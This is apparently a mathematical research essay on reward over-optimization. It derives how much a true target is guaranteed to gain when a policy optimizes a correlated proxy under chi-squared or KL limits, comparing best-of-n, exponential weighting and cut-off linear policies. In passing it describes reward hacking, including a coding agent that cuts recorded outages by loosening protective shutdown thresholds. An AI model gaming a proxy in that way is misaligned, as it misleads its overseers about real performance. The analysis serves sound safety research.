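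We can picture quantities with mean zero as arrows. The length of an arrow is the standard deviation, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows is their correlation. The proxy and target then have length 1, and w − 1 has length D. Let A be the angle between w − 1 and the proxy, and B the angle between the proxy and the target:

cos A = a/D and cos B = r.

The target gain is D times the cosine of the angle between w − 1 and the target. That angle can be at most A + B, which happens when the proxy's arrow lies between the other two in the same plane. So the exact worst case is

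D · cos(A + B).

Expanding the cosine gives the formula of Liu and colleagues.

The underlying fact about correlations is older than its use for proxies. *When is correlation transitive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers three variables where the first correlates with the second and the second with the third. If these correlations are x and y, then the correlation of the first with the third is at least

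xy − √((1 − x²)(1 − y²)),

and this bound is tight. A commenter derives it from the triangle inequality for distances on a sphere. If both correlations are equal, they must exceed 1/√2, or about 0.71, to guarantee a positive third correlation. For proxies, the three variables are the density ratio, the proxy and the target.

The angles also show that, for a policy that raises the proxy, the worst case improves as r or a increases and gets worse as D increases. The guarantee therefore stays valid if r or a is underestimated or D is overestimated. For example, a developer who knows only that r is at least 0.8, a is at least 1 and D is at most 1.5 can put these limits into the formula and get a valid guarantee of 0.13.

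Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, projected two reward functions onto the directions in which policies can change the occupancy measure, then measured the angle between the projections. This angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Unlike the angle B, it does not depend on the base distribution P. When they increased the optimization pressure in a large set of small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of the experiments.

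### Is the first guarantee weak?

Liu and colleagues describe the earlier guarantee as "weak" against a worst-case reward, and the abstract on Liu and colleagues' conference page makes a similar criticism. This is only partly right. In terms of the angles, the earlier bound is

D · (cos A − sin B) / cos B.

It is zero when cos A = sin B, so when A + B is 90 degrees. The exact worst case is zero at the same point. Both bounds are positive if

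a/D > √(1 − r²)

and negative if a/D is smaller. For the question of whether any improvement is guaranteed, the earlier bound is therefore as good as the exact one.

The two bounds differ in size. Subtracting the earlier bound from the exact one gives

D · tan B · (1 − sin(A + B)).

If r is below 1 and the policy has moved at all, this is zero only when A + B is 90 degrees. So the earlier bound is exact where it changes sign and too low everywhere else. By the proof of Theorem 5.1, equality requires U − rV to be a multiple of w − 1, but away from the sign change, a target with this property has the wrong variance and correlation. In the highway example, the target that would fall by 1.65 has a variance of 4.6 instead of the required 1.

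How much the difference matters depends on r:

- **When the guarantee is positive,** the earlier bound is always at least 1/(1 + √(1 − r²)) times the exact one. This is 70 percent at r = 0.9, and it never drops below half. The ratio is lowest when a = D.
- **When the guarantee is negative** and the proxy has not fallen, the earlier bound can be up to 1/r times as low as the exact one. This hardly matters at r = 0.9, but at r = 0.1 the factor can reach ten.

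For example, with a = 1, D = 1.5 and r = 0.1, the earlier bound is −4.92 and the exact worst case is −1.01. The earlier bound is weak here, since the mean-shift inequality alone rules out anything below −1.5. But a designer who only wants to know whether the policy is certain to beat the base distribution gets the same answer from both formulas.

This comparison applies to an already chosen policy. The two formulas can rank policies differently, so training on one instead of the other may lead to different behaviour.

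### Keeping the top share of a normal proxy

Top-fraction selection shows how much the new information adds. Suppose the proxy is normally distributed and we know only that its correlation with the target is r = 0.9, not how the target otherwise varies with it. Selecting the top share q of outcomes gives a proxy gain of a = φ(z)/q, where φ is the standard normal density and z is the threshold that a share q of outcomes exceeds. The distance is √((1 − q)/q), as before.

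| Share kept | Proxy gain a | Distance D | Exact worst case | Earlier bound | Gain if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 3.00 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 1.58 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 9.95 | −1.78 | −1.86 | 2.40 |

When the proxy's distribution was unknown, the lowest possible gains for these three rows were −0.44, −1.31 and −4.34. Knowing that the proxy is normal makes the first two positive. In the last row, the possible loss is smaller than before but still large.

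With r = 0.9, a positive guarantee requires a/D to be above 0.44. For a normal proxy, the ratio is 0.80 when the office keeps the top half, 0.58 for the top tenth and 0.27 for the top hundredth, and the guarantee disappears when the office keeps less than about 3.9 percent. The ratio falls because strict selection treats nearly identical proxy scores very differently. When the office keeps only the top hundredth, an outcome just above the cutoff becomes 100 times as likely, and one just below it is ruled out. Most of the distance D then has little to do with raising the proxy.

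Stricter selection therefore needs a stronger correlation. The guarantee is positive if r exceeds √(1 − (a/D)²), which is 0.60 for the top half, 0.81 for the top tenth, 0.96 for the top hundredth and 0.994 for the top thousandth.

Best-of-16 moves the policy less far from the base distribution than keeping the top tenth does. With a normal proxy, a = 1.77 and D = 2.69, so the guaranteed gain at r = 0.9 is 0.70. The previous section allowed any proxy distribution, and the corresponding limit there was −1.17.

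The worst target for the top tenth rises steadily with the proxy, by 1.21 standard deviations for each standard deviation of U, but drops by 1.79 standard deviations at the selection threshold. The means, variances and correlation don't rule out such a drop, but it would be a remarkable coincidence for it to occur at the threshold the office happened to choose. Each policy has its own worst target, and the worst target for keeping the top tenth is not the worst for keeping the top fifth.

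The last column of the table is r · a, which is the gain when proxy and target are jointly normal and also the midpoint between the lowest and highest possible gains. The gain can range from 0.52 to 2.64 for the top tenth, and from −1.78 to 6.58 for the top hundredth. *When is correlation transitive* shows that if three variables are random directions in space, subject to two known correlations, the expected third correlation is the product of those two. By the same argument, a target chosen at random from the admissible ones would gain r · a on average. Real targets are not chosen at random, though, and a commenter on the post argues that a causal model of the variables is more useful than either rule.

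### Tasks where no policy has a positive guarantee

A strong enough correlation makes the guarantee positive for any policy with a positive proxy gain and a finite distance. For a fixed correlation, however, there may be no available policy with a high enough ratio a/D. This happens when the base distribution already has the highest possible proxy mean, since a can then never be positive. Laidlaw and colleagues show in Lemma A.3 that it can also happen when some policy improves both the proxy and the target, and they construct such a task for every r between 0 and 1.

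At r = 0.5, the construction has three equally common outcomes. The policy can change how often the first two occur, but not how often the third does.

| Outcome | Base share | Proxy | Their target | Another target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First option | 1/3 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| Second option | 1/3 | 0 | −1.22 | 1.22 |
| Bad weather | 1/3 | −1.22 | 0 | −1.22 |

Suppose the policy always picks the first option instead of the second. The proxy gain is 0.41 and D is 0.82. The target in the fourth column rises by 0.82, the largest gain possible for any target at this distance. But the target in the last column has the same mean, variance and correlation with the proxy, and it falls by 0.41. Someone who knows only the second moments cannot tell the two targets apart. The exact worst case is −0.41, and the earlier bound is −0.60.

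The two bounds always change sign together, so Lemma A.3 also holds for the exact worst case, and a loose inequality is not the reason the guarantee is missing. In this example, the correlation with the second target comes entirely from the bad weather, where both quantities are low, so it is no reason to prefer the first option to the second.

For correlations above one half, Laidlaw and colleagues add a fourth outcome that scores badly on both the proxy and the target and that the policy cannot change. At r = 0.9, this outcome accounts for eight ninths of the correlation. A proxy can therefore correlate strongly with the target on past data because both reflect conditions that nobody controls, and be a poor guide to the choices the policy makes.

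By contrast, Lemma A.4 shows that for every r between 0 and 1, there is a task in which some policy has a positive lower bound and the policy that maximizes the bound is also the best one for the target. In Laidlaw and colleagues' example, the proxy and target are identical wherever the policy has a choice and opposite where it has none.

An arithmetic error in the proof halves the chi-squared divergence. With the correct value, the ratio a/D in the example is √((1 + r)/2), which is above √(1 − r²) only if r is greater than one half. At r = 0.2, no policy in the example has a positive bound.

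The lemma is still true, and a simpler example proves it. Four outcomes are equally common under the base distribution, and the policy controls only how probability is split between the first two.

| Outcome | Proxy | Target |
|---|---|---|
| First option | √2 | √2 · r |
| Second option | −√2 | −√2 · r |
| Good weather | 0 | √2 · √(1 − r²) |
| Bad weather | 0 | −√2 · √(1 − r²) |

Both columns have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is r. If the policy shifts toward the first option, w − 1 is a multiple of the proxy, so a = D. The exact guarantee is r · D, which is positive however small r is. Always choosing the first option maximizes both bounds and is also the best policy for the target. With r = 0.2, this policy has D = 0.71 and a guaranteed gain of 0.14.

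The correlation is weak in this example only because the proxy leaves out the weather, which the policy cannot change. The correlation coefficient does not distinguish this harmless omission from an error about the policy's own options. The guarantee is positive because the policy's entire departure from the base distribution goes toward raising the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues know of no general condition that ensures a positive bound.

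A positive guarantee compares the policy only with the base distribution, so it does not show that the policy is close to the best possible one. Laidlaw and colleagues add a corollary for a base distribution that is already good. If its target mean is within ε standard deviations of the best achievable value, then a policy with a guaranteed gain of g standard deviations is within ε − g standard deviations of that value.

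### Outcomes that the base distribution never produces

If the policy reaches an outcome with a base share of zero, even once in a million attempts, D is infinite and both bounds guarantee nothing.

The guarantee weakens gradually as an outcome becomes rarer under P. Suppose r = 0.9, the proxy gain is 1, and the optimized policy produces one outcome 1 percent of the time that has a very small probability p under the base distribution. That outcome adds about 0.01²/p to D².

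| Base share of the outcome | D is at least about | Exact worst case is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 32 | −13 |
| 1 in a billion | 316 | −137 |

The other 99 percent of the policy's behaviour cannot make up for this. A rare outcome can have an extremely low target value without much effect on the target's variance under P, and a policy that visits it 1 percent of the time then has a large average loss. As the outcome's base share approaches zero, the policy's worst-case average target value falls without limit.

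The bounds apply equally to useful and dangerous discoveries. Laidlaw and colleagues mention a task in which a policy can improve both the proxy and the target, but only by doing something the reference policy never does. No correlation measured under the reference policy, even a correlation of 1, can guarantee that improvement.

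## Which policy has the largest guaranteed gain, and how large is it?

If the proxy is normally distributed and its correlation with the target is 0.9, no policy can guarantee a target gain above about 0.81 standard deviations. Mild optimization comes close to that limit, and strong optimization loses the guarantee altogether. Both facts follow from maximizing the exact worst case,

r · a − √(1 − r²) · √(D² − a²),

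over policies, as Liu and colleagues propose. In this section, the policy chooses once, and it can give the outcomes that P covers any shares it likes.

### Ratios that are linear in the proxy

The second term vanishes if D = a, which happens when the density ratio is linear in the proxy:

w = 1 + aU.

The guaranteed gain is then r · D. No policy at the same distance can guarantee more, because the worst-case gain, D · cos(A + B), is largest when A = 0, as it is for this policy.

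In the highway example, the ratio w = 1 + U reduces the probability of congestion and of slow but steady flow to 0, leaves ordinary traffic at 0.15, doubles light traffic to 0.70 and triples the blocked ramp to 0.15. The proxy gains 1, and every target with a correlation of 0.40 gains exactly 0.40, including the original target, even though the ramp is blocked three times as often. This is the largest guaranteed gain in the example. The harsher policy from the first section raised the proxy more, by 1.26, but lowered the target by 0.70.

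The linear ratio 1 + aU cannot have a above 1 here, because it would be negative at U = −1, and no outcome can have a negative share. A normal proxy has no lowest value, so the ratio is negative somewhere for every positive a.

### The cut-off linear policy

The best remaining option is a linear ratio that stops at zero:

w = c · max(U − k, 0).

The policy drops every outcome that scores below the cutoff k. Above the cutoff, the ratio equals c(U − k), where the slope c makes the shares add up to 1.

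To see why this form is best, fix the proxy gain a. The guarantee is then highest when D is lowest, so we need the smallest mean square of w. Let w be the cut-off ratio with proxy gain a, and let w′ be the ratio of any other policy with the same proxy gain. Then

E_P(w′²) − E_P(w²) = E_P((w′ − w)²) + 2 · E_P(w(w′ − w)).

The first term on the right cannot be negative. For the second, we write w = c(U − k) + n, where n is c(k − U) below the cutoff and 0 above it. The c(U − k) part contributes nothing, because w and w′ have the same mean and the same proxy gain. The product nw is zero, so only E_P(nw′) is left, and it cannot be negative because n and w′ never are. So the mean square of w′ is at least that of w.

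A chi-squared penalty produces the same policy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the cut-off linear ratio maximizes the mean proxy score minus β · D²/2. The slope c is 1/β, so a smaller β gives a steeper ratio and a higher cutoff. In the paper's setting, a language model answers prompts that it does not choose, so the ratio must average 1 over the answers to each prompt. Each prompt therefore has its own cutoff, but the slope is the same.

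They also sample from this policy without training a model. Their algorithm draws N answers, finds the cutoff at which the ratios average 1, and then accepts new answers with probability proportional to their ratios. In their test on grade-school math problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the accuracy of their algorithm did not fall as they drew more answers.

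Maximizing the earlier bound of Laidlaw and colleagues also gives a cut-off linear ratio, but with a different cutoff, because for a given proxy gain that bound is also highest when D is lowest. With a normal proxy, the choice between the two formulas hardly matters. At r = 0.9, maximizing their bound gives k = 0.43 instead of 0.27, and the exact guarantee at that cutoff is 0.807 instead of 0.813. At r = 0.7, the guarantee is 0.41 instead of 0.42.

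### A ceiling on the guarantee

If the proxy is normal, the proxy gain grows without limit as the cutoff rises, but the guaranteed gain in the target does not. To see why, suppose the target rises linearly with the proxy up to some score k and is flat above it. In standard units, this target is min(U, k) minus its mean, divided by its standard deviation.

When k = 0.27, the target's correlation with a normal proxy is 0.9. The target rises by 1.49 standard deviations for each standard deviation of the proxy until U reaches 0.27, and then stays at 0.81, so no policy can raise its mean above 0.81. Someone who knows only the second moments cannot rule this target out, so no policy can guarantee a gain above 0.81.

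The cut-off linear policy with k = 0.27 reaches the ceiling. The worst target for any policy is a linear function of w and U, and above the cutoff w is linear in U. At k = 0.27 the slopes of the two terms cancel there, so the policy's worst target is the flat-topped one.

The worst cases for top-fraction selection had an implausible drop exactly at the selection threshold. A target that stops improving is much easier to believe. For example, longer answers may be more useful up to a point and no better after that.

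The same calculation gives the ceiling for other correlations, always with a normal proxy:

| Correlation r | Best cutoff k | Share of outcomes above the cutoff | Ceiling on the guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.34 | 91% | 0.23 |
| 0.7 | −0.68 | 75% | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | −0.28 | 61% | 0.56 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 39% | 0.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.71 | 24% | 1.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.50 | 7% | 1.62 |

At r = 0.7, the best policy discards only the lowest quarter of outcomes and shifts weight gradually toward the top. The largest guaranteed gain stays above zero for every positive r, because a low enough cutoff makes w almost exactly linear. In the previous section, the tasks without a positive guarantee all included outcomes, such as bad weather, whose shares the policy could not change. Such restrictions can lower the largest guaranteed gain but cannot raise it.

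The ceiling applies only to the guaranteed gain. If proxy and target are jointly normal, the actual gain is r · a, which keeps growing with the proxy gain.

The shape of the proxy also matters. Suppose the proxy is a pass/fail check that 1 percent of outcomes pass. If a policy treats all passing outcomes alike and all failing outcomes alike, its ratio takes only two values and is therefore linear in the proxy. A policy that keeps only the passing outcomes has D = a = 9.95, which guarantees a gain of 8.95 at r = 0.9. If 99 percent of outcomes pass instead, the same policy guarantees a gain of only 0.09. With a pass/fail proxy, more optimization never removes the guarantee, provided that training does not favour some passing outcomes over others.

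### Four ways of optimizing a normal proxy

Few developers use the cut-off linear policy. They more often use best-of-n, or train with a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the mean proxy score minus a multiple of the KL divergence weights outcomes exponentially. For a normal proxy, its ratio is

w = exp(tU − t²/2),

where t grows as the penalty shrinks. The proxy gain is t, the KL divergence is t²/2 and D² is exp(t²) − 1.

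The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n for best-of-n and log(1/q) for keeping the top share q. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the best-of-n formula to measure optimization pressure. The table gives the setting with the highest guarantee for each method at r = 0.9, and the point beyond which the guarantee is negative.

| Method | Best setting | Proxy gain a | Distance D | KL (nats) | Guaranteed gain | Guarantee turns negative |
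|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off linear | k = 0.27 | 1.41 | 1.76 | 1.23 | 0.81 | k = 1.55 (3.2 nats) |
| Best-of-n | n = 8 | 1.42 | 1.81 | 1.20 | 0.80 | n between 50 and 60 (3.1 nats) |
| Top-fraction selection | top 21% | 1.37 | 1.94 | 1.56 | 0.64 | top 3.9% (3.2 nats) |
| Exponential weighting | t = 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.53 | t = 1.65 (1.4 nats) |

(A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural.)

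Best-of-8 nearly reaches the ceiling because its ratio happens to resemble the optimal one. One standard deviation above the mean, its ratio is 2.4 and the optimal cut-off linear ratio is 2.6. At two standard deviations, the two ratios are 6.8 and 6.2. Top-fraction selection does worse because its ratio jumps at the threshold and is flat above it.

Exponential weighting has the lowest peak guaranteed gain, even though it raises the proxy more than any other policy with the same KL divergence. At 1.23 nats, the KL divergence of the best cut-off linear policy, exponential weighting raises the proxy by 1.57, compared with 1.41 for the cut-off linear policy. But its guaranteed gain is only 0.16, compared with 0.81 for the cut-off linear policy. Exponential weighting gets the extra proxy gain by making the very highest scores far more common, which adds much more to the chi-squared divergence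 than to the KL divergence.

Exponential weighting loses its guarantee at 0.6 nats if r = 0.7. Even a nearly perfect correlation of r = 0.99 only doubles the limit, from 1.4 nats to 2.8 nats.

The actual target can also rise and then fall as optimization gets stronger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) works through an example with five possible outputs and no sampling error. The true reward starts at 0.31. Exponential weighting raises it to about 0.67, and stronger weighting then lowers it to 0.40. Selecting the highest-scoring of several draws raises it to about 0.68, but with more draws it approaches 0.10, because one output with a high score and a low true reward is selected more and more often.

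### Is 1.4 nats a lot?

*A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) describes KL regularization as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models. Its purposes include preventing over-optimization of the reward and keeping the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

The limit of 1.4 nats applies to a whole answer. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) explains that the KL divergence for a sequence is the expected sum of the divergences at each token (roughly, each word or part of a word). For an answer of 1,000 tokens, 1.4 nats is an average of 0.0014 nats per token, so a small per-token divergence can be well beyond the range where the guarantee is positive.

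Researchers now study much larger distances. Aouad and colleagues drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts and tested selection up to best-of-8,192, which has a KL divergence of about 8.0 nats. At that distance, the guaranteed gain for r = 0.9 is about −24 standard deviations. A positive guarantee requires a correlation above 0.998 for best-of-8,192 and above 0.999999 for exponential weighting at the same KL divergence.

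They also derive how the KL budget should grow with the data used to train the reward model. If people have compared M pairs of answers, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt, the budget should grow like log(pM). Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons. Setting the budget equal to log(pM) gives 5.7 nats if one answer in a thousand is relevant and 12.6 nats if all are. These budgets are far above 1.4 nats because the derivation assumes much more than a correlation. In particular, it assumes that the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a normal distribution, which rules out the extreme losses that second moments allow.

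The paper's experiments used a large reward model as the target and trained smaller models to imitate it. The best gains from best-of-n and exponential weighting followed nearly the same curve as the amount of training data grew. The table above compares worst cases, so the wide gap it shows between the two methods need not appear with an ordinary target.

Some reported KL values are not comparable with 1.4 nats because they limit each update rather than the total distance from the reference model. *LoGRA* (2026), a paper on more efficient reinforcement learning for large models, tests constant per-update KL budgets of 0.00015 and 0.0015. Average accuracy late in training was 71.0 percent with the smaller budget, 63.4 percent with the larger one and 70.3 percent with no KL control.

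A limit on the KL divergence of each update only loosely constrains the total. With exponential weighting, the divergence grows with the square of t, so 800 equal steps in one direction multiply it by 640,000. At 0.00015 nats per step, the total would be 96 nats, far beyond the limit on the total. If the steps went in unrelated directions, it would be about 0.12 nats, well within that limit. A developer who wants to use the bound therefore has to measure the distance from the reference model directly.

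### The reference policy must already be capable

Staying close to the reference policy also limits how much a policy can improve. Apply the mean-shift inequality to the indicator of some event, such as solving a hard problem. If the event has probability p under the reference policy, a policy at distance D can raise this to at most

p + D · √(p(1 − p)).

At D = 1.76, the distance of the best cut-off linear policy for r = 0.9, the limits are:

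| Success rate of the reference policy | Highest possible success rate at D = 1.76 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 63% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.7% |
| 1 in a million | 0.18% |

Training under a chi-squared limit can therefore make a fairly capable reference policy much more reliable, but it cannot turn one that almost never succeeds into one that usually does.

The corollary of Laidlaw and colleagues from the previous section is only a partial answer, because it needs a reference policy that is already good. With a normal proxy and r = 0.9, the ceiling on the guaranteed gain is 0.81 standard deviations. If the reference policy is 0.9 standard deviations below the best achievable value, a policy with that gain falls short of the best by at most 0.09. If the reference policy is 5 below, the shortfall could still be as large as 4.19.

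A developer could try to go further in stages, treating the optimized policy as the new reference, but would have to measure the correlation again. If the true target is the flat-topped one, it is constant over everything the optimized policy does, so the proxy is no longer correlated with it and there is no basis for a second round.

### Why weak pressure can make a poor proxy useful

A different model also has its best result at an intermediate level of optimization. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an agent that knows its environment well and maximizes a proxy reward for outcomes. They measure the proxy's quality by its mutual information with the true reward, which is roughly the number of bits the designer has conveyed about the true reward. Under their conditions, a fully capable agent causes a catastrophe unless that number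 is enormous. Their example is a coding agent for an electricity grid that reduces recorded outages by loosening the thresholds for protective shutdowns.

Their Theorem 3, which they call Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent under a KL constraint. The agent starts with an even mix of the best "uninformed" policies, those chosen without any information about the environment or the true reward. It then shifts weight toward policies with a high proxy value, and the pressure λ sets how strongly it does so. The theorem states that, however few bits we allow, there is some proxy within that limit and some positive λ for which the agent does better on average than any uninformed policy. The only substantive condition is that some policies in the starting mix sometimes turn out better than others.

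A short calculation shows what this has in common with the bounds on correlated proxies. For small λ, the weight on each policy changes in proportion to λ times its proxy value, measured from the average. The mean true reward therefore changes by about λ times the covariance between proxy value and true value, and even a little information can make this covariance positive on average. With a normal proxy and small t, the guarantee for exponential weighting is approximately

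r · t − √(1 − r²) · t²/√2.

The gain is proportional to t and the possible loss to t², so a sufficiently small t always gives a positive guarantee.

The two results rest on different assumptions, though. Marklund and colleagues average over random environments and true rewards, whereas the guaranteed gain holds for every target with the given second moments. An agent in their model could do well on average and still do badly for the reward its designer has in mind. They also assume that the true reward lies between −1 and 1, while a known variance allows the target to be arbitrarily low at sufficiently rare outcomes.

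Their theorem shows that a suitable proxy and pressure exist, but not how large the gain is or how to find λ for a proxy the designer already has. The correlation bound gives both, but the designer must first measure r under the reference policy, and the optimized policy must produce only outcomes that the reference policy also produces. The second requirement holds automatically in the theorem because the starting mix gives equal weight to every policy in a finite set.

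## What does a small squared error in a learned reward guarantee?

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between its scores and the true rewards, rather than by its correlation with them. Like correlation, this error is based on second moments under the base distribution P, so its guarantee also weakens as a policy moves away from P. The error can be used to bound how far a policy falls short of a better one, which is harder than showing that the policy beats the base distribution. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the root of the mean squared error is 0.1. A cautious optimizer's average true reward is then at most 0.4 below that of a policy that always picks from the quarter of outcomes with the highest true rewards.

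### Squared error and correlation

In this section, the proxy U and the target V are not standardized. Both are in units of the true reward, and e is the root of the mean squared error:

e² = E_P((U − V)²).

If U and V have means m_U and m_V and standard deviations s_U and s_V under P, then

e² = (m_U − m_V)² + (s_U − s_V)² + 2 · s_U · s_V · (1 − r).

The first term comes from a constant offset, the second from a difference in spread, and the third from imperfect correlation. The best linear rescaling of the proxy removes the offset and leaves an error with standard deviation √(1 − r²) · s_V, so the correlation determines how small rescaling can make the error for a given s_V.

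Conversely, if e is below s_V, the correlation is at least √(1 − e²/s_V²). The guarantee from an error of 0.1 therefore depends on how much the true reward varies. If half of the answers earn 1 and half earn 0, s_V is 0.5 and the correlation is at least 0.98. But if s_V is 0.1, a reward model that gives every answer the average true reward also has an error of 0.1, and its scores are useless for choosing between answers.

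A large squared error can also be harmless. Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that multiplying a reward model by a positive constant changes its squared error but not which answer best-of-n selects.

### The coverage coefficient

The mean gap between proxy and target under an optimized distribution Q is E_P(w(U − V)). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most e times the root of E_P(w²), so

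E_Q(V) ≥ E_Q(U) − e√C, where C = E_P(w²) = 1 + D².

C, the coverage coefficient of Q, is the mean of w under Q. On average, an outcome drawn from the policy is C times as likely under the policy as under the base distribution. C is 1 for the base distribution itself, 1/q for a policy that keeps the top share q of outcomes, and about n/2 for best-of-n. A low C means that the base distribution covers the policy well.

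If we know only e, this bound is tight, because the gap U − V could be proportional to w. If we also know that the average gap under P is zero, D can replace √C. For a standardized proxy after the best rescaling, the bound is then r · a − √(1 − r²) · D, which is slightly lower than the exact worst case derived earlier from the correlation.

### Regret against a better policy

Regret is the amount by which a policy's mean target reward falls short of a comparison policy's. To limit it, suppose a developer chooses the policy Q that maximizes E_Q(U) − e√C. Let Q* be any comparison policy, with coverage coefficient C*. Then

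E_Q(V) ≥ E_Q(U) − e√C

≥ E_Q*(U) − e√C*

≥ (E_Q*(V) − e√C*) − e√C*

= E_Q*(V) − 2e√C*.

The first line is the bound above. The second holds because Q has the highest penalized score of all policies. The third applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to Q*, whose true reward may be higher than its proxy score. So the regret is at most 2e√C*.

The chosen policy's coverage coefficient, C, does not appear in the result. If the developer maximized the proxy without a penalty, the same argument would bound the regret by e√C* + e√C, and C could be very large. In reinforcement learning, rating each policy by the lowest reward the evidence allows is called pessimism.

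For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong answer earns 0. A comparison policy that simply drops the wrong answers has C* = 1/p, where p is the reference policy's success rate. With e = 0.1, the guarantee is:

| Success rate of the reference policy | C* | Guaranteed success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 72% |
| 25% | 4 | 60% |
| 10% | 10 | 37% |
| 5% | 20 | 11% |
| 4% | 25 | 0% |

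Once C* reaches 25, the regret bound is 1, the whole range of the reward, so it guarantees nothing. Halving the error to 0.05 raises this threshold to C* = 100.

The developer needs an estimate of e to set the penalty. An overestimate is safe but weakens the guarantee. If the estimate is twice the true error, the regret bound rises from 2e√C* to 3e√C*.

The bound also allows the chosen policy to do worse than the base distribution, by up to 2e. This can happen because the penalty e√C barely rises as a policy starts to move away from the base distribution, while the possible error in its proxy gain grows in proportion to D. If the penalty is eD instead, the same four lines, applied to gains over the base distribution, show that the regret is at most 2eD*, where D* is the distance of Q*. When Q* is the base distribution, D* is zero, so the chosen policy cannot do worse than the base distribution.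 Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, also work with differences in reward. They train on human comparisons, which provide information only about such differences, and they measure the error on the difference between two answers to the same prompt.

### How much better could another method do?

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for every method that sees only sampled answers, their probabilities and their proxy scores. For any base policy and any C* from 16 up to the highest value the base policy allows, there is a case with error e in which the method's regret is at least ¼ · e√C*.

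A simple case shows why such a limit is unavoidable. Suppose the answers fall into 25 equally common groups, and the reward model gives every answer the same score. The true reward is 0.5 higher than the score in one group and equal to the score in the others. The mean squared error is 0.25/25 = 0.01, so e = 0.1. The scores don't distinguish the groups, and every method gives at least one group a share of 1/25 or less. If that group is the one with the higher reward, the method gains at most 0.02, while a policy that always picks from it gains 0.5. The regret is then at least 0.48, with C* = 25.

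With more groups, the same construction forces a regret of nearly e√C*, about half the upper bound, so in general no method can improve on the pessimistic guarantee by much more than a factor of two. The result with the constant ¼ is weaker, but it also covers base policies whose answers cannot be divided into equal groups.

### The sense in which a chi-squared penalty is optimal

A penalty on C itself, which is a chi-squared penalty, can achieve the same guarantee as a penalty on its square root. For any β above zero,

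e√C ≤ βC/2 + e²/(2β),

because the right side minus the left side is a square, (√(βC) − e/√β)²/2. If a policy maximizes E_Q(U) − βC/2, the four-line argument therefore limits its regret to

e√C* + βC*/2 + e²/(2β).

The second term is the loss from too much caution, and the third is the loss from exploiting errors in the proxy. At β = e/√C*, the total is again 2e√C*. Huang and colleagues prove the same three-term bound, up to constant factors, for their sampling algorithm, which produces the cut-off linear policy described in the previous section. The algorithm needs a number of draws roughly proportional to √C*/e.

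"Optimal" here means that, for a well-chosen β, the worst-case regret is within a constant factor of the lower bound. The penalty may not give the best result for a particular reward model. The best β depends on C*, which a developer rarely knows. Setting β = e doesn't require knowing C*, but it gives a weaker bound, which is 0.80 instead of 0.60 when e = 0.1 and C* = 9.

### Small errors and large losses

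Without a penalty, optimization can fail completely even when the error is very small. With e = 0.1, the reward model can be wrong by the full range of 1 on one percent of answers. If its highest-scoring answer is among them, a policy that always gives that answer may earn no true reward. Reducing e to 0.001 limits such answers to one in a million, but a language model can produce far more than a million different answers.

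A small enough error guarantees low regret if there are few outcomes and the base distribution covers them all. If every outcome has probability at least p under the base distribution and the proxy's root-mean-square error is e, the regret from maximizing the proxy is at most e√(2/p), because the proxy can be wrong about both the best outcome and the chosen one. For a million equally common answers, guaranteeing regret below 0.1 requires e to be below about 0.00007. But for any fixed error above zero, there are base distributions under which the regret can be nearly 1.

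A KL penalty does not reliably prevent this. In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues construct an example with four answers, two of which are too rare for the data to cover. Here it is for a dataset of 100 comparisons:

| Answer | Base share | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Rare and good | 0.5% | 1 | 0 |
| Rare and bad | 0.5% | 0 | 1 |
| Common and bad | 49% | 0 | 0 |

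There is about a 13 percent chance that neither rare answer appears in the 100 comparisons. The data then don't show which rare answer is the good one, and in this example training has picked the wrong one. The error is again e = 0.1. The policy should do about as well as always giving the safe answer, for which C* is only 2, though nobody could expect it to find the rare good answer. The next table gives the regret relative to always giving the safe answer when training subtracts β times the KL divergence, or β times D²/2, from the learned reward.

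| Penalty strength β | Regret with a KL penalty | Regret with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

With a KL penalty at β = 0.05, the policy almost always gives the rare bad answer. Exponential weighting multiplies the odds of that answer against the safe one by about 22,000, which far outweighs its being 100 times rarer. With a chi-squared penalty, the bad answer becomes only 12 times as common as before. For any rewards between 0 and 1, the density ratio can reach about e^(1/β) with a KL penalty, but cannot exceed 1 + 1/β with a chi-squared penalty.

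In this example, a KL penalty of moderate strength still works fairly well. Huang and colleagues extend the construction so that no choice of β gives a good result. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) also finds KL regularization strictly worse than chi-squared regularization in the worst case. Its guarantee for a KL penalty depends on the least well covered policy that training could produce, while its guarantee for a chi-squared penalty depends only on the comparison policy. The difference is small if training cannot move far from the reference policy.

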